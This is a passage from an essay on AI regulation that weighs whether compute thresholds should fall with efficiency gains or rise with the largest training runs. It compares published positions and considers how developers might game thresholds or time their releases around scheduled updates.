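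Updating a compute threshold can mean lowering or raising it, depending on its aim. A threshold meant to cover every model above a fixed level of capability has to fall as methods improve, while one meant to cover only the leading models has to rise with the largest training runs. If efficiency triples and the largest runs grow fourfold each year, a threshold that starts at 10^25 FLOP would, after three years, have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP for the first aim or rise to 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP for the second.

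| Aim | Threshold after three years |
|---|---|
| Same capability as at the start | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Same number of operations | 10^25 FLOP |
| Same distance from the largest run | 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP |

The highest is more than 1,700 times the lowest. Pistillo and colleagues discuss defining thresholds in effective compute, much as governments adjust sums for inflation. That would produce the falling version, though there is no agreed way to measure E. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) supports the rising version and predicts that only a few companies will attempt frontier runs, each once or twice a year. Kumar and Manning find that a threshold set at a tenth of the compute of the largest run would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

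Defenders of compute thresholds mostly assume that the thresholds are hard to game. Pistillo and colleagues argue that a developer can't cut compute much without losing capability. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to lie to the government about it. That is a good reason to expect little fraud, but a company can also lower its count legally, for example by training a small model on a large one's answers. The article proposes dealing with changing methods by also counting compute used for reinforcement learning or inference, and by covering any model that performs as well as those above the threshold.

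In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball argues for dropping compute thresholds because training is becoming more efficient. If the threshold rises, smaller developers will soon reach the same capability below it, and if it stays the same, it will eventually cover much of the industry. He is right about both, and his argument doesn't depend on regulation having caused the savings. But if ordinary progress would make models cheaper to train anyway, repealing the threshold won't slow that progress. Only savings that the threshold itself induces count against having one, and nobody has measured any.

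*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues for looking beyond compute without relying on any of the three mechanisms. It predicts that diminishing returns will shrink the lead of the largest models until frontier capability is available almost everywhere. In the equation used here, a laboratory with a hundred times the compute always leads by 20 points if all else is equal, so the prediction requires b to fall as models grow.

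The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Ball would accept reporting requirements at the frontier, and Transformer would restrict a model only after tests had found it dangerous. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds as a compromise between what should bring scrutiny and what a regulator can measure. A rising threshold seems a reasonable way to decide which new models to test first, but it is a poor way to track dangerous abilities once they reach cheaper models. Transformer explicitly leaves that problem aside.

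Neither side says much about developers' expectations, which an update schedule would affect. A developer that expects the threshold to rise from 10^25 to 10^26 in three months has a reason to delay a release until then. If the threshold were updated every quarter, a company planning a long training run wouldn't know which threshold would apply when the run ended. A formula published years ahead, such as a tenth of the largest known run, would let developers plan, and their responses would be easier to forecast. Developers would still have to guess the size of their competitors' largest run.
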